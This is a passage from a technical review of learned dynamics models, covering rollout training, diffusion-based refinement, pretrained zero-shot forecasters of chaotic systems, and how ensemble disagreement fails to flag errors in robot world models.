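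At one step, the order reversed, and teacher forcing's relative error was 0.009 lower on 300 short windows. It did better in only six of the ten episodes, so this result is less certain than the long-horizon one.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) gives the comparison at more horizons and also compares models trained to predict one step with models trained on eight. A ratio above 1 means the single-step method did worse. The last teacher-forcing ratio is 5.0 instead of 5.9 because the audit uses a different error measure.

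| Horizon | Error of teacher forcing / rollout training | Error of one-step / eight-step training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.02 s) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 24 steps (0.48 s) | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 steps (2 s) | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 368 steps (7.4 s) | 5.0 | 5.4 |

A developer who compared only one-step errors would choose the worse method for any prediction longer than a fraction of a second. From step 29 onward, the teacher-forced model did worse than assuming the robot stays in its last observed state.

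Rollout training reduced the error at two seconds, but not enough to beat a simple forecast that the robot would keep its last measured velocity. The robot travelled 1.5 metres in that time, and the position error was 0.84 metres for the teacher-forced model, 0.51 metres for the rollout-trained model and 0.45 metres for the constant-velocity forecast. The rollout-trained model beat the constant-velocity forecast only at the longer horizon of 7.4 seconds.

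The test horizon also affected Singh's own conclusions. An initial test at eight steps seemed to confirm the developers' claim, but the result was inconclusive once Singh counted only non-overlapping trajectories. Singh then committed to a new rule for 368 steps before running the models that settled the question.

### Does damping explain the advantage?

To find out why rollout training helped, Singh started pairs of simulations from almost identical internal states and measured how fast they separated.

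| Steps predicted in training | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of a small difference, per second | +0.61 | +0.44 | −0.43 | −1.13 | −1.38 |

Over two seconds, a small difference grows 3.4-fold in the models trained on one step and shrinks to 42% of its size in those trained on eight. Singh attributes the reversal to this, but it probably explains only part of it. With these growth rates and the one-step error ratio of 0.86, the constant-error formula from earlier gives an error ratio of about 1 at 24 steps, where the measured ratio was 1.8. The one-step-trained models may also make larger new errors once a rollout has left the recorded path, because their training contained no such states.

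Among other models in the audit, damping did not always go with accuracy. The developers' released model amplified small differences at 0.70 per second, yet its errors were low. It had about 750 times as much training data, possibly including the test episodes. Of 17 simulators that did worse at 100 steps than holding the last state, 15 showed no growth of small differences, so a model can damp its errors and still settle on the wrong motion.

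The reversal persisted when training lasted four times as long, and it appeared in all five pairs of perceptrons and all five pairs of Transformers. In a fourth design, a recurrent state-space model, teacher forcing was never worse at 100 steps, but Singh's version of that design failed so badly in rollouts that the comparison provides little evidence.

These results come from a single 200-second simulated recording of one robot trotting on flat ground without falling. The held-out episodes differ from the training episodes mainly in the robot's commanded speed and turning rate. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence about long rollouts of familiar motion, but very weak evidence about unfamiliar starting states.

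### Pulling predictions back towards the data

Even rollout training may not keep a simulation realistic for thousands of steps. Liu and colleagues began with a fluid model whose training included multi-step rollouts. It was accurate at first but eventually drifted from realistic flows. Their remedy, the Self-refining Neural Surrogate (SNS), corrects the states during the rollout.

The method trades one-step accuracy for long-run consistency. A model that uses the previous state exactly as given can make the most accurate next prediction, but it also carries forward any error in that state. Adding noise to the previous state hides small errors, along with some real detail. With enough noise, the previous state contains no usable information, and the model can only generate a typical state of the system, which is realistic but useless as a forecast. When Liu and colleagues increased the noise,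 the predicted flow fields became smoother and less accurate, as this account implies.

Earlier methods mostly set this balance by hand. SNS estimates it at every step, using a diffusion model, which is a network trained to turn noise into realistic data in many small steps:

1. An ordinary model predicts the next state.
2. The diffusion model estimates how much noise the previous and new states appear to contain.
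3. The program adds that amount of random noise to each.
4. The diffusion model removes the noise gradually, first from the previous state and then from the new one.
5. The cleaned new state becomes the input to the next step.

Liu and colleagues tested SNS on Kolmogorov flow, a two-dimensional fluid driven by a wave-shaped force, for 15,000 steps from 20 random starts. The simulations refined by SNS kept a realistic energy spectrum. Thermalizer, an earlier method that cleans each new state without using the previous one, did about as well on the spectrum but reproduced changes over time less faithfully. A third method, which generates every state by diffusion, remained stable but made the flow too smooth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was unfair, because the third method used only 200 denoising steps and the other two used 1,000.

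On a two-layer model of ocean and atmospheric turbulence, SNS ran for 20,000 steps from five starts, while the competing methods failed. Liu and colleagues accept that some of those methods might have worked with more tuning, and SNS needed a larger network for this system. The evidence is mostly plots, with no single score for long-run accuracy. Refinement also adds many network evaluations to each step.

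### What happens from an unfamiliar start?

Rollout training, noise and refinement all teach a model to return from a slightly wrong state to a recorded trajectory. A new initial condition is a different problem, because the state is correct and the model should predict the trajectory that starts from it.

Near the edge of the training range, the correction can therefore be a mistake. Suppose pendulum recordings extend evenly up to releases at 90°, and training adds noise with a standard deviation of 1° to the angle. In the middle of the range, a noisy input is about as likely to have come from a lower recorded angle as from a higher one, so the effects roughly balance. But every training input at 91° came from a recorded state at 90° or less, on average about 89.5°. The model minimizes its training loss by predicting what follows from 89.5°, which is wrong for a pendulum actually released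 at 91°. A few degrees further out, there are almost no training examples.

Rollout training could cause a similar fault in a multistable system. If a prediction crosses a basin boundary, its target is still the recorded trajectory, which settles on the original side. Training then pushes the model to send states just beyond the boundary to the wrong attractor. A refiner such as SNS could make a related error by treating an unfamiliar but correct state as a noisy version of a familiar one. Both errors are inferred from how the methods work, and their size in practice is unknown.

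No published experiment appears to have trained the same model with and without rollouts, then tested both versions from initial conditions increasingly far outside the training range. For noise, the closest evidence comes from Stachenfeld and colleagues, who tested turbulence simulators on initial conditions outside the training distribution. They report that noise, extra constraints in the loss and more varied training data can help, but that generalisation remains difficult. More varied data can supply information about new regions, which noise around the old data cannot. The 2024 comparison of rollout methods also included tests outside the training range, but these changed the system's parameters instead of its starting state. Its average errors also combine these tests with tests inside the range.

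The robot audit gives indirect evidence that simulators can be wrong about states far from their training data. Singh trained walking controllers in three of the rebuilt simulators, which were accurate on held-out recordings. The controllers drove the simulations to states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as the developers' own controller did. The simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of episodes, but the same controllers fell every time in a separate physics simulation.

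## Do models pretrained on many systems cope with new conditions?

Most of the models described so far learned a single system or a family of closely related ones. Since 2025, several groups have trained one model on simulations of many systems and used it to forecast systems that were not in its training data. In this approach, called zero-shot forecasting, the user supplies a stretch of the new system's trajectory, called the context, and the model continues it without further training. A model that had learned how dynamical systems behave in general might also predict motion in regions that the context does not cover.

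### A new system or a new starting state?

Suppose a model has trained on thousands of systems, none of them a pendulum, and is given a recording of a pendulum swinging 10° to each side. Forecasting the next few swings tests the model on a new system, but the pendulum only returns to states already in the recording. Predicting its motion after a release from 120° would also test the model on a new initial condition.

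Most published tests are of the first kind. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, average their results over 20 random initial conditions for each of 135 chaotic systems. They obtained these conditions by cutting random segments from one long simulated trajectory per system. Each segment served as the context, and the forecast began where the segment ended. The context and the states to be predicted therefore came from the same attractor, and longer contexts covered more of it.

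Many of these models have no separate input for an initial condition, because they continue whatever stretch of motion they are given as context. To test one from a new initial condition, the user must supply some of the true motion that follows it, so the model is given part of what it should have to predict.

### Three pretrained models

Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025) introduced DynaMix in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*. The model combines ten small recurrent networks, has about 10,000 parameters and was trained on 34 simulated systems. At each step, it compares the current state with the context to set the weight of each network.

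Hemmer and Durstewitz tested DynaMix on 54 unseen systems with three variables each, using contexts of 2,000 steps and rollouts of 10,000. DynaMix reproduced the systems' long-run statistics better than general-purpose forecasting models such as Chronos, and its ten-step error was about as low as the best of theirs. On the Lorenz system, DynaMix's rollout had a largest Lyapunov exponent of 0.96, close to the true 0.87. Chronos's was 0.02, so its forecast was almost periodic. However, three models trained directly on each context reproduced the frequencies better than DynaMix, with median spectral distances of 0.08–0.09 against 0.16.

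Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained Panda on far more systems. They started with 129 known chaotic systems, altered their parameters at random and combined them in pairs so that one system drove the other. They kept the combinations that passed several tests for chaos, which left about 20,000 systems. Panda is a transformer with 21 million parameters that reads the context in blocks of 16 time steps. On 9,300 held-out systems, it had a lower trajectory error than DynaMix, Chronos and two other general-purpose models.

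Each team's model did well on that team's own test. Hemmer and Durstewitz point out that Panda's training data included variants of their test systems, which makes DynaMix's better long-run statistics on those systems more impressive. Lai and colleagues made their test systems with the same procedure as their training systems, which may have favoured Panda.

The third model, *ChaosNexus*, was trained on Panda's collection of systems. It processes the context at several time scales, and its loss penalises both errors at each step and differences between the predicted and true distributions of states.

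Lai and colleagues also tested whether it helps more to train on more systems or on more trajectories per system. They held the total amount of data fixed and varied the mix, from one trajectory for each of 20,000 systems to 128 trajectories for each of about 156. Error on unseen systems fell as the number of systems rose. *ChaosNexus* similarly reports that adding data from the same systems hardly helped. Both experiments measured accuracy on new systems, so adding initial conditions could still be the better choice for predicting a familiar system from unfamiliar starts.

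### Forecasting by copying

Context parroting is a forecasting method that needs no training. It takes the last few readings in the context, finds the earlier stretch that most resembles them, and copies what followed it. Zhang and Gilpin made this a baseline after noticing that Chronos often forecasts chaotic systems the same way.

Suppose the context contains ten readings of a pendulum's angle, in degrees, taken every quarter of a second:

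0, 7, 10, 7, 0, −7, −10, −7, 0, 7

The last two readings, 0 and 7, also appear at the beginning, followed by 10, 7, 0 and −7, so the program predicts those four values. The forecast is correct, and continuing to copy the earlier readings in order would keep it correct for as long as the pendulum swings without friction. The program uses no information about gravity or the length of the rod.

Suppose somebody releases the same pendulum from rest at 120°, and the program receives the next two readings, 120 and 104. The closest earlier pair is 10 and 7, so the program predicts 0, −7 and −10. The real pendulum would be at about 55° a quarter of a second later and would then swing up to 120° on the other side. A parroted forecast can contain only values already in the context, so it can never reach −120°. For the same reason, if the context comes from one basin of a multistable system, parroting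 cannot predict an attractor in another basin.

Copying can score well on both short-term error and long-term statistics within the region that the context covers. A close match follows the true trajectory for a while, which keeps the short-term error low. The copied states also come from the real attractor, so their distribution and frequencies are nearly right. With contexts of 512 readings, Zhang and Gilpin found that parroting beat all six pretrained models they tested, including DynaMix and Chronos, on both trajectory error and the distribution of states. Chronos did better than parroting on shorter contexts, so it must do more than copy.

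Copying improves with a longer context, at a rate that depends on the attractor. Zhang and Gilpin show that the distance to the best match shrinks in proportion to

(context length)^(−1/d)

where d is the attractor's fractal dimension, a measure of how fully it fills the space around it. If d is 2, a context four times as long halves the initial error. By the logarithmic law for chaotic systems, that extends the forecast by only ln 2, or 0.7, Lyapunov times. If d is 10, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much context.

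*ChaosNexus* compares parroting with the pretrained models on Panda's 9,300 test systems. Lower is better in every column. Trajectory error is a percentage with a maximum of 200. Two unrelated bell-curve series centred on zero would score about 144.

| Model | Trajectory error, 128 steps | Trajectory error, 512 steps | Distribution of states (KL divergence) | Fractal dimension error | Frequency error |
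|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNexus | 68.9 | 100.3 | 1.2 | 0.203 | 1.56 |
| Panda | 69.6 | 102.3 | 2.4 | 0.227 | 1.65 |
| DynaMix | 70.4 | 103.0 | 6.9 | 0.145 | 1.64 |
| Chronos (large) | 82.7 | 103.0 | 11.7 | 0.219 | 2.39 |
| Context parroting | 92.1 | 114.4 | 6.1 | 0.106 | 0.65 |

Parroting has the largest trajectory errors but the best scores for fractal dimension and frequency. The first three models are too close to rank on trajectory error. The average divergences for DynaMix and parroting are also very uncertain, with reported 95% intervals of about ±20 and ±18.

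In the table, DynaMix has a much lower trajectory error than parroting, whereas Zhang and Gilpin found the opposite. The two comparisons used different test systems and may also have used different inputs. Zhang and Gilpin had every model forecast one variable at a time, so DynaMix lacked information about how the variables affect one another.

Copying also helps explain why the better model depends on the forecast horizon. Lai and colleagues compared Panda with a version of Chronos that they trained further on their own systems. Panda's distribution of states was closer to the truth over 512 steps (a divergence of 3.93 against 4.72) but slightly further from it over 3,584 steps (6.39 against 6.05). Panda's long forecasts eventually drift towards the average, while Chronos keeps repeating pieces of the context.

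### One parameter between copying and chaos

DynaMix itself turns out to be close to a copying method. In July 2026, *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* described what happened when its researchers replaced DynaMix's parts with simpler ones. The long-run statistics on the 54 test systems got no worse. The end result was DynaBase, a model that in its simplest form has one parameter, α:

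next state = successor of nearest context state + α × (current state − nearest context state)

At each step, DynaBase finds the context state nearest to the current one and looks up the state that followed it. The term in brackets is the difference between the prediction and the recording, and α determines what happens to that difference.

- If α is 0, the gap disappears and the model replays the recording. When each state includes several past readings, this is exactly context parroting, and it always ends in a repeating cycle.
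- If α is 1, the gap stays the same and the model copies the recorded change from one state to the next.
- If α is above 1, the gap grows until a different context state becomes the nearest. Repeated growth and switching can produce chaos that stays within bounds.

So α plays the part of L, the error multiplier in the earlier one-variable example.

The researchers fitted α in two ways. Minimising the one-step error mostly gave values below 1, which rule out chaos, although all 54 test systems are chaotic. Choosing the α whose 10,000-step rollout best matched the true distribution of states gave a median α of about 1.01. The largest Lyapunov exponents of these rollouts correlated at 0.90 with the true ones, compared with 0.18 for the one-step fit.

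According to the researchers, this happens because a one-step loss penalises every local deviation and so favours staying close to the recording. The fit can also come out too low when the real system rotates the gap between neighbouring states. Suppose that in one step the system stretches the gap by 2% and rotates it by 15°. Multiplying by a single number cannot rotate the gap, so the best one-step fit is 1.02 × cos 15°, or 0.985. The model therefore shrinks a gap that grows in the real system.

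One version of DynaBase was usually chaotic and the other was not, yet the two did not differ significantly in ten-step error or in their frequencies. A short test would therefore not have revealed the problem.

With α fitted to each test system, DynaBase generally outperformed DynaMix, Panda, Chronos and three models trained on the same data. It also did about as well as the models trained on the new system when α was fixed at 1.006, a value obtained from 30 other systems, which removes the need for fitting. On this benchmark, then, most of the information in a good forecast can come from the context, so a high score is weak evidence that pretraining has taught a model general rules of motion.

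### Did an accurate orbit model learn gravity?

Even a model that predicts new systems accurately may not have learned the law behind their motion. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits. The transformer received the positions of a planet and its sun at regular intervals and predicted their next positions. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

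Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had learned gravity by training it further on a small set of examples labelled with the force on the planet. A model that already used Newton's law internally should need few such examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The researchers then searched for a formula that described its predictions. The formula they found did not resemble Newton's law, and it changed with the sample of solar systems.

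A broader version of the test repeats this with many small artificial datasets in which the answers depend only on the quantities that matter in Newton's theory, such as relative position, velocity and mass. A model that organises what it has learned around those quantities should give related outputs for similar states. The orbit model's outputs showed this pattern only weakly.

One reply is that a model can be useful without recovering the law. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that his description was almost perfectly accurate. A model that fits an ellipse to the observed part of an orbit can also predict new orbits, because a single planet bound to a star always follows an ellipse. It would fail if a second planet pulled strongly on the first, but these simulations left out forces between planets. Whether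 a model copes with new conditions therefore depends on whether the pattern it uses still holds there.

A transformer need not fail this way. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the original model received positions. Its input encoding divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own symbol, so the model had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. It learned this only roughly, which made it hard to work out the distances that gravity depends on.

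They then used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training contexts. With a long context, the transformer learned to fit ellipses. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the force. So accurate orbit predictions alone would not show which method a model uses.

Vafa and colleagues' test is also limited, because it measures how readily a model can output the force after a little extra training rather than how well it predicts trajectories from unusual initial conditions.

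### Starting outside the context

DynaMix can start from a state outside the context, because its rule takes the current state and the context as separate inputs. Hemmer and Durstewitz tried this on three oscillators with two variables each, although DynaMix had trained only on three-variable systems. Plots show the forecasts moving towards the correct cycle from several such states, but the researchers give no error values.

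These results are encouraging, but the test is easy. Each oscillator has only one attracting cycle, so a context that includes the cycle already shows where the forecasts should end. The new initial conditions are in domain under the definition based on basins of attraction. The model still has to predict the path to the cycle, and it is hard to judge how well it does so without error figures.

DynaBase did worse on one of these oscillators, the Selkov system. With α at 0, it jumped straight onto the recorded cycle. With α at 1, it did not approach the cycle, because it kept copying the motion of the nearest recorded state.

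The pendulum shows why neither value of α works. For a release from rest at 120°, the nearest state in a recording of 10° swings is the turning point at 10°, which is followed by 7°. The predicted next angle is 7° with α at 0 and 117° with α at 1, while the true angle is 104°. An α of 0.88 would give the right answer for this step, but the recording of small swings gives no way to find it. In the Selkov test, the researchers refitted α to a short extra trajectory, outside the original context, that began away from the cycle. This improved the predictions, though some mismatch remained.

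Changes in a system's long-run behaviour are harder still to predict. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested Panda on a simulated food chain that can collapse. Panda accurately predicted several cycles whether or not the food chain was heading for collapse, but its forecasts drifted over longer periods and it could not reliably detect the collapse.

Zhang and Gilpin recommend testing abilities that copying cannot provide, such as predicting behaviour in regimes absent from the context. A multistable system would allow such a test if the context came from one basin and the starting state from another. No published study appears to have tried this with the pretrained models described here. The test should include context parroting and DynaBase as baselines, and the system should be asymmetric so that a model cannot use symmetry to infer the unseen behaviour.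 Panda might be at a disadvantage if the unseen attractor were a resting state, because Lai and colleagues excluded from its training data any systems that settle to rest.

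## Can learned robot simulators be trusted in unfamiliar states, or warn when they cannot?

In most of the tests so far, a researcher chose the initial conditions, but when a robot uses a learned dynamics model to decide how to move, a program chooses them. The program may be a planner, which tries many sequences of actions in the model and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Engineers can also use the model as a simulator to train a new controller, or policy (the rule that turns the robot's state into an action), by trial and error. In both cases, the program favours states where the model predicts high reward, and some of those predictions are high only because the model is wrong.

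### Why optimisation finds a model's errors

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that would all earn a true reward of 100. Half stay in familiar states, where the model's errors in predicted reward have a standard deviation of 1. The other half pass through unfamiliar states, where the standard deviation is 10. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the highest predicted reward will be about 103 among the familiar plans and about 130 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will almost certainly choose an unfamiliar plan and overestimate its reward by about 30, even though the model's average error is zero.

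*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this problem a formal definition. A model is exploitable if there are two controllers, A and B, for which

true reward of A > true reward of B
predicted reward of B > predicted reward of A

The paper proves that such a pair nearly always exists when the set of possible controllers is large. The exceptions are models that rank all controllers in their true order and cases where all controllers earn the same reward. The proof covers systems with finitely many states and actions. It does not establish how much reward the robot would lose or whether an optimiser would find the pair. The paper also derives a prediction horizon within which a weaker form of exploitation, one that ignores small reversals, cannot occur.

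Planners that look only a short way ahead may exploit a model's errors very little. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual rewards when swinging up a simulated two-link pendulum. It suggests that the short horizon and replanning at every step, which restarts each prediction from the true state, both helped. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested whether planners that follow the model's gradients exploit errors more than planners that sample actions at random. All of them overestimated the reward by similar amounts, from 2.05 to 2.19 with ten-step plans and from 2.41 to 2.56 with 30-step plans.

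A controller trained entirely inside a model gets no such corrections. The controllers that kept falling in the robot audit described earlier were trained this way.

### An early test with a real robot

A learned model can predict poorly under a new controller, even one that nobody has optimised against the model, because the controller takes the robot to different states. In 2020, Agudelo-España, Zadaianchuk and colleagues published *A Real-Robot Dataset for Assessing Transferability of Learned Dynamics Models* to measure this effect. They recorded the angle, velocity and torque of each joint in a small three-joint robot arm 1,000 times a second.

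In the recordings for the main test, the arm followed wave-shaped paths under four kinds of controller. The paths were slow (up to 3.75 cycles per second) or fast (3.75 to 7.5), and covered either the left part of the arm's workspace or all of it. For each kind, the researchers made 50 recordings of 14 seconds, using 38 for training, 3 for choosing settings and 9 for testing. A second set of recordings used random torques.

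They trained every model on the slow, left-side recordings, about nine minutes of motion, and tested it on all four kinds of recording. Neural networks ranked best on new recordings from the training controllers, but a linear model that received the last ten readings ranked best under the other controllers. Flexible methods generally ranked higher on familiar motion and simpler ones on unfamiliar motion, so choosing a model by its ordinary test error would have led a developer to the wrong one for unfamiliar motion.

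Every method's error was substantially higher under the new controllers. The researchers attribute this partly to the change in data and partly to the arm's more aggressive motion, which may be harder to predict. The dataset includes training recordings for all four kinds of controller, so a comparison model trained on all of them could separate the two causes.

The results are less informative about rollouts because most of the models predicted the state in a single jump to the chosen horizon, which ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps (a thousandth of a second to a second). Only the models based on the arm's equations of motion advanced step by step. Their predictions were perfect in simulation but poor on the real arm, probably because the equations left out effects such as motor behaviour.

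### Predicted walking, actual falling

A two-legged robot provides a clearer example of a model overestimating a controller. *Beyond Domain Randomization* trained a dynamics model on recordings from a single well-trained controller, then used it to predict how another controller would perform. The model predicted steady walking, but in the reference physics simulator the robot collapsed at once under that second controller.

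The single controller's recordings covered few of the states that the other controller would reach. To test whether variety helps, the researchers kept the amount of data fixed at 40,000 steps and varied the number of controllers that produced it. They then trained a new controller inside each model and measured its normalised reward in the physics simulator. The reward was 0.15 with one source controller, 0.42 with 50 and 0.90 with 320. Most of these sources were the same controller at earlier stages of training, so getting the variety took little extra work.

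The researchers then adapted a model to two conditions that the robot's original training had not covered: a 15-kilogram load, about 80% of the robot's weight, and an oily floor. For each condition, they recorded about 30 minutes of real motion from 20 controllers, updated the model and retrained the controller inside it. The original controller failed in all five real trials under each condition. The retrained controller succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oil. A learned model can therefore be useful for training a controller for new conditions if the model is updated with recordings from those conditions. The trials do not show what the model could have predicted without those recordings.

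### A simulated walker that ignores friction

Some models may miss the effect of a new condition even after observing a little of it. DreamerV3 is a widely used system that learns a dynamics model and trains a controller on the model's rollouts. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) examined its predictions for a simulated two-legged walker. They argue that such models continue a motion smoothly without representing the forces behind it.

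Their measure compares each predicted state with a simple continuation of the one before. If the walker's torso is at height z and moving vertically at speed v, the continuation after a time step Δt is height z + vΔt and the same speed v. The measure is

average over the rollout of |predicted next state − simple continuation|²

| Horizon | Real physics | DreamerV3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 steps (0.4 s) | 0.000042 | 0.0077 | about 180 |
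| 64 steps (1.6 s) | 0.000086 | 0.0026 | about 30 |

These ratios come from a single training run. They also do not support the researchers' argument alone, because a model that only continued the existing motion would score zero. DreamerV3's predictions departed from smooth motion far more than the real walker did. Much of the departure was a jump in the first step or two, after which the predictions were smooth, so the ratio falls at the longer horizon.

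The evidence for the argument comes from making the floor more slippery, which reduced the trained controller's reward from about 650 to 200. At the 64-step horizon, the measure changed with friction in real physics, but showed no detectable change in DreamerV3's rollouts. This held for three training runs. A fourth model, trained on a wide range of friction values, also showed no detectable change, but the difference between its response and that of real physics was too uncertain to establish.

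Before each prediction, the model received only five observations, covering an eighth of a second. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge that this is less than one cycle of the walk and may contain little evidence of friction. Even a perfect model might not have detected a slippery floor from so little information. A test with a longer observation period would show whether DreamerV3 can use evidence of friction when it is available.

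### Warning by disagreement

The usual way to find where a learned model is likely to be wrong is to train an ensemble, a group of models that differ in their random initial weights and sometimes in which recordings they use. Training on the same or similar data makes their predictions similar in familiar states, but they can differ elsewhere, so wide disagreement suggests that the models had too little data about that kind of state.

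A training program can then subtract the disagreement from the predicted reward:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × disagreement

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table uses made-up numbers to show the penalty's effect on a robot choosing between three motions. The predicted reward for lunging is too high because the model's training data contains no lunges.

| Motion | Predicted reward | Disagreement | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 |
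|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunge | 12 | 5 | **11.5** | 7 | −38 |
| Walk | 9 | 0.5 | 8.95 | **8.5** | 4 |
| Stand still | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | **5** |

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) found the same pattern with a four-legged robot, ANYmal D. Their method, now called RWM-U, adds an ensemble of five predictors to the Robotic World Model. With the penalty weight λ at 0.5 or below, controllers earned high rewards in the model but often collided or failed to walk when tested on the true dynamics. With λ at 2 or above, they mostly stood in place, while a λ of 1 worked. The researchers also trained a controller from about an hour of recordings of the real robot and ran it on the hardware. Those recordings contained no falls, so the penalty only had to keep the new controller close to motion that already worked.

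The two-legged robot study tested both the penalty and the length of the training rollouts. The table gives success rates over 500 simulated trials.

| Penalty strength | Rollout length | Success with heavy load | Success on slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 s | 94.4% | 77.6% |
| 1 | 2 s | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 2 s | 83.4% | 60.4% |
| 1 | 0.2 s | 91.2% | 86.6% |
| 1 | 20 s | 71.4% | 12.6% |

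The right penalty helped most on the slippery floor, but it could not make up for rollouts that were too long. In both studies, finding the best penalty strength required testing controllers outside the learned model, which a developer who has only recordings cannot do safely.

### Right order, wrong size

A warning signal ranks well if it is larger where the error is larger, and, separately, it is calibrated if its size matches the size of the error. Suppose a model's errors on three plans are 1, 2 and 3 metres and its stated uncertainties are 1, 2 and 3 centimetres. The ranking is perfect, so a planner could use it to avoid the plan with the largest error. But a robot that used the stated uncertainties to decide how close to walk to a ledge could fall, because the actual errors are 100 times larger.

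Singh also tested how well disagreement between RWM-U's ensemble members tracks its prediction error. In 100-step rollouts of the released model, the rank correlation between the two was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Part of this correlation arises because both tend to grow during a rollout, but disagreement also ranked errors better than the step count did. But it greatly understated the size of the errors. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of errors were smaller than one standard deviation of the members' predictions, compared with the 68% expected if that spread were calibrated and the errors followed a bell curve.

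Part of the shortfall was already present after one step, when just 16% of errors were within one standard deviation. Spread measures how much the five networks differ, so it misses any error they all share. If none of them can represent some feature of the robot's motion, they will all make the same mistake.

RWM-U's design makes shared errors more likely. Its five predictors are small output layers on one common network, so each shares 89% of its parameters with the others. If the common network discards some information about the robot, none of the predictors can use it. Singh also trained ensembles of fully separate networks. On held-out recordings, these improved the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps by a factor of 1.8 and raised coverage by 6 percentage points. They also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so independence may not explain the whole gain.

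The longer rollouts add another problem because RWM-U averages the five members' predictions at each step and gives every member that average as its next input. This erases the differences between members before they can build up. In the earlier one-variable example, if the members' one-step predictions differ by 0.001 and each step multiplies existing differences by 1.05, the difference reaches 2.6 after 100 steps when each member continues from its own prediction. It is still 0.001 when they all continue from the average.

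When Singh let each member of the released model continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. This is still less than half the target, because the members share errors that running them separately does not expose. The original procedure's low coverage matters less when the spread is used as a penalty, because the penalty is meant to reflect the error of one further step from the current state, so the spread does not need to accumulate. The spread is misleading when read as the total error of the rollout.

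Each RWM-U member also estimates its own random noise, which might have made up some of the difference, but a flaw in the loss drives this estimate towards zero. Training draws a random prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ and penalises its squared distance from the true value y. On average, this penalty is

(μ − y)² + σ²

The loss is lowest when σ is zero, whatever the true noise. RWM-U does not use σ in its reward penalty, so this flaw affects the controller less than it affects anyone who reads σ as a measure of noise.

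Some other methods are designed to keep predictions consistent throughout a rollout. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe, 2026) uses one network with random weights in its last layer. The method draws a set of weights at the start of each rollout and keeps it to the end, so every rollout follows one possible version of the dynamics. On recordings of a real balancing robot, the method's best version for long predictions had a median error of 0.021 after 100 steps, versus 0.371 for standard one-step training. But on several simulated systems, its uncertainty ranges contained the true trajectory less often than those of an older method.

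Singh did not train any controllers on the corrected uncertainties, so the practical effect of RWM-U's poor calibration is unknown. The rank correlation of 0.90 also comes from recordings of familiar motion only, so disagreement may not rank errors as well in unfamiliar states.

### How can every member be wrong in the same way?

The pendulum fitted to small swings shows how disagreement can fail outside the training range. Suppose five models have all learned the rule

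acceleration = −kθ

with values of k between 0.98 and 1.00. At 2 radians, their predictions lie between −1.96 and −2.00, while the true acceleration is −0.91. The error is more than 25 times the full range of the predictions. The members agree because they all continue the same straight line, and no amount of small-swing data would make them disagree.

More flexible networks may spread out, but how far they spread can depend on how the programmer set up training. Floryan showed that a linear network keeps its random initial weights in directions where the data never vary. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) reports a related result for ensembles of linear models, where doubling the size of the initial weights quadruples the variance between members in those directions, even though the data are unchanged. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which the training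 loss has a single best solution. All the members then converge to it and their disagreement disappears, even if the data leave real doubt about the answer.

Tests on robot models that predict from images confirm that disagreement can become a poor guide to error away from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) measured how well disagreement ranked one such model's errors in predicting image features. The correlation was 0.678 when a controller trained for the task chose the actions, but close to zero (0.027) when the actions were random.

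In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) measured the error in physical distance. They trained three predictors on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, then compared runs that were identical except for a change in conditions.

| Change | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Floor becomes slippery | 2.79 times as large | 0.77 times as large |
| Friction with the block increases | 1.45 times as large | 1.07 times as large |
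| Unfamiliar actions, after 10 steps | 2.6 times as large | 1.2 times as large |

The disagreement signal largely missed unfamiliar physics, although it did respond to unfamiliar images. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor. A change in lighting, which did not affect the block's motion, increased disagreement by 13%, more than either change in friction did.

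To find out why, Khan and Šiljak removed the evidence of motion from the predictors' input. Each predictor normally receives three successive images, which together show how the block is sliding. Replacing the two earlier images with copies of the latest one changed the prediction error on the slippery floor by less than 3%, so the predictors had apparently not learned to use the block's past motion. In training, friction never changed and the block moved only when the robot pushed it, so the latest image and the action were nearly enough for prediction. Adding more predictors of the same kind would not help, because none of them would detect the sliding.

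The study used one task and three ensemble members with much less training than the published model. But the published model also did not account for the block's motion, so the shorter training does not explain that part of the result.

Disagreement can also become a less reliable warning over long rollouts. *Biased Dreams* (2026) found that one family of models tends to drift back towards states well covered by the training data, even when the real system does not. Disagreement then shrinks while the true error grows, and the predicted rewards can become too optimistic. Khan and Šiljak did not see this drift in their model, where disagreement kept rising over 50 steps. However, its rank correlation with error at a given step fell from 0.56 for one-step predictions to 0.22 by step 15.

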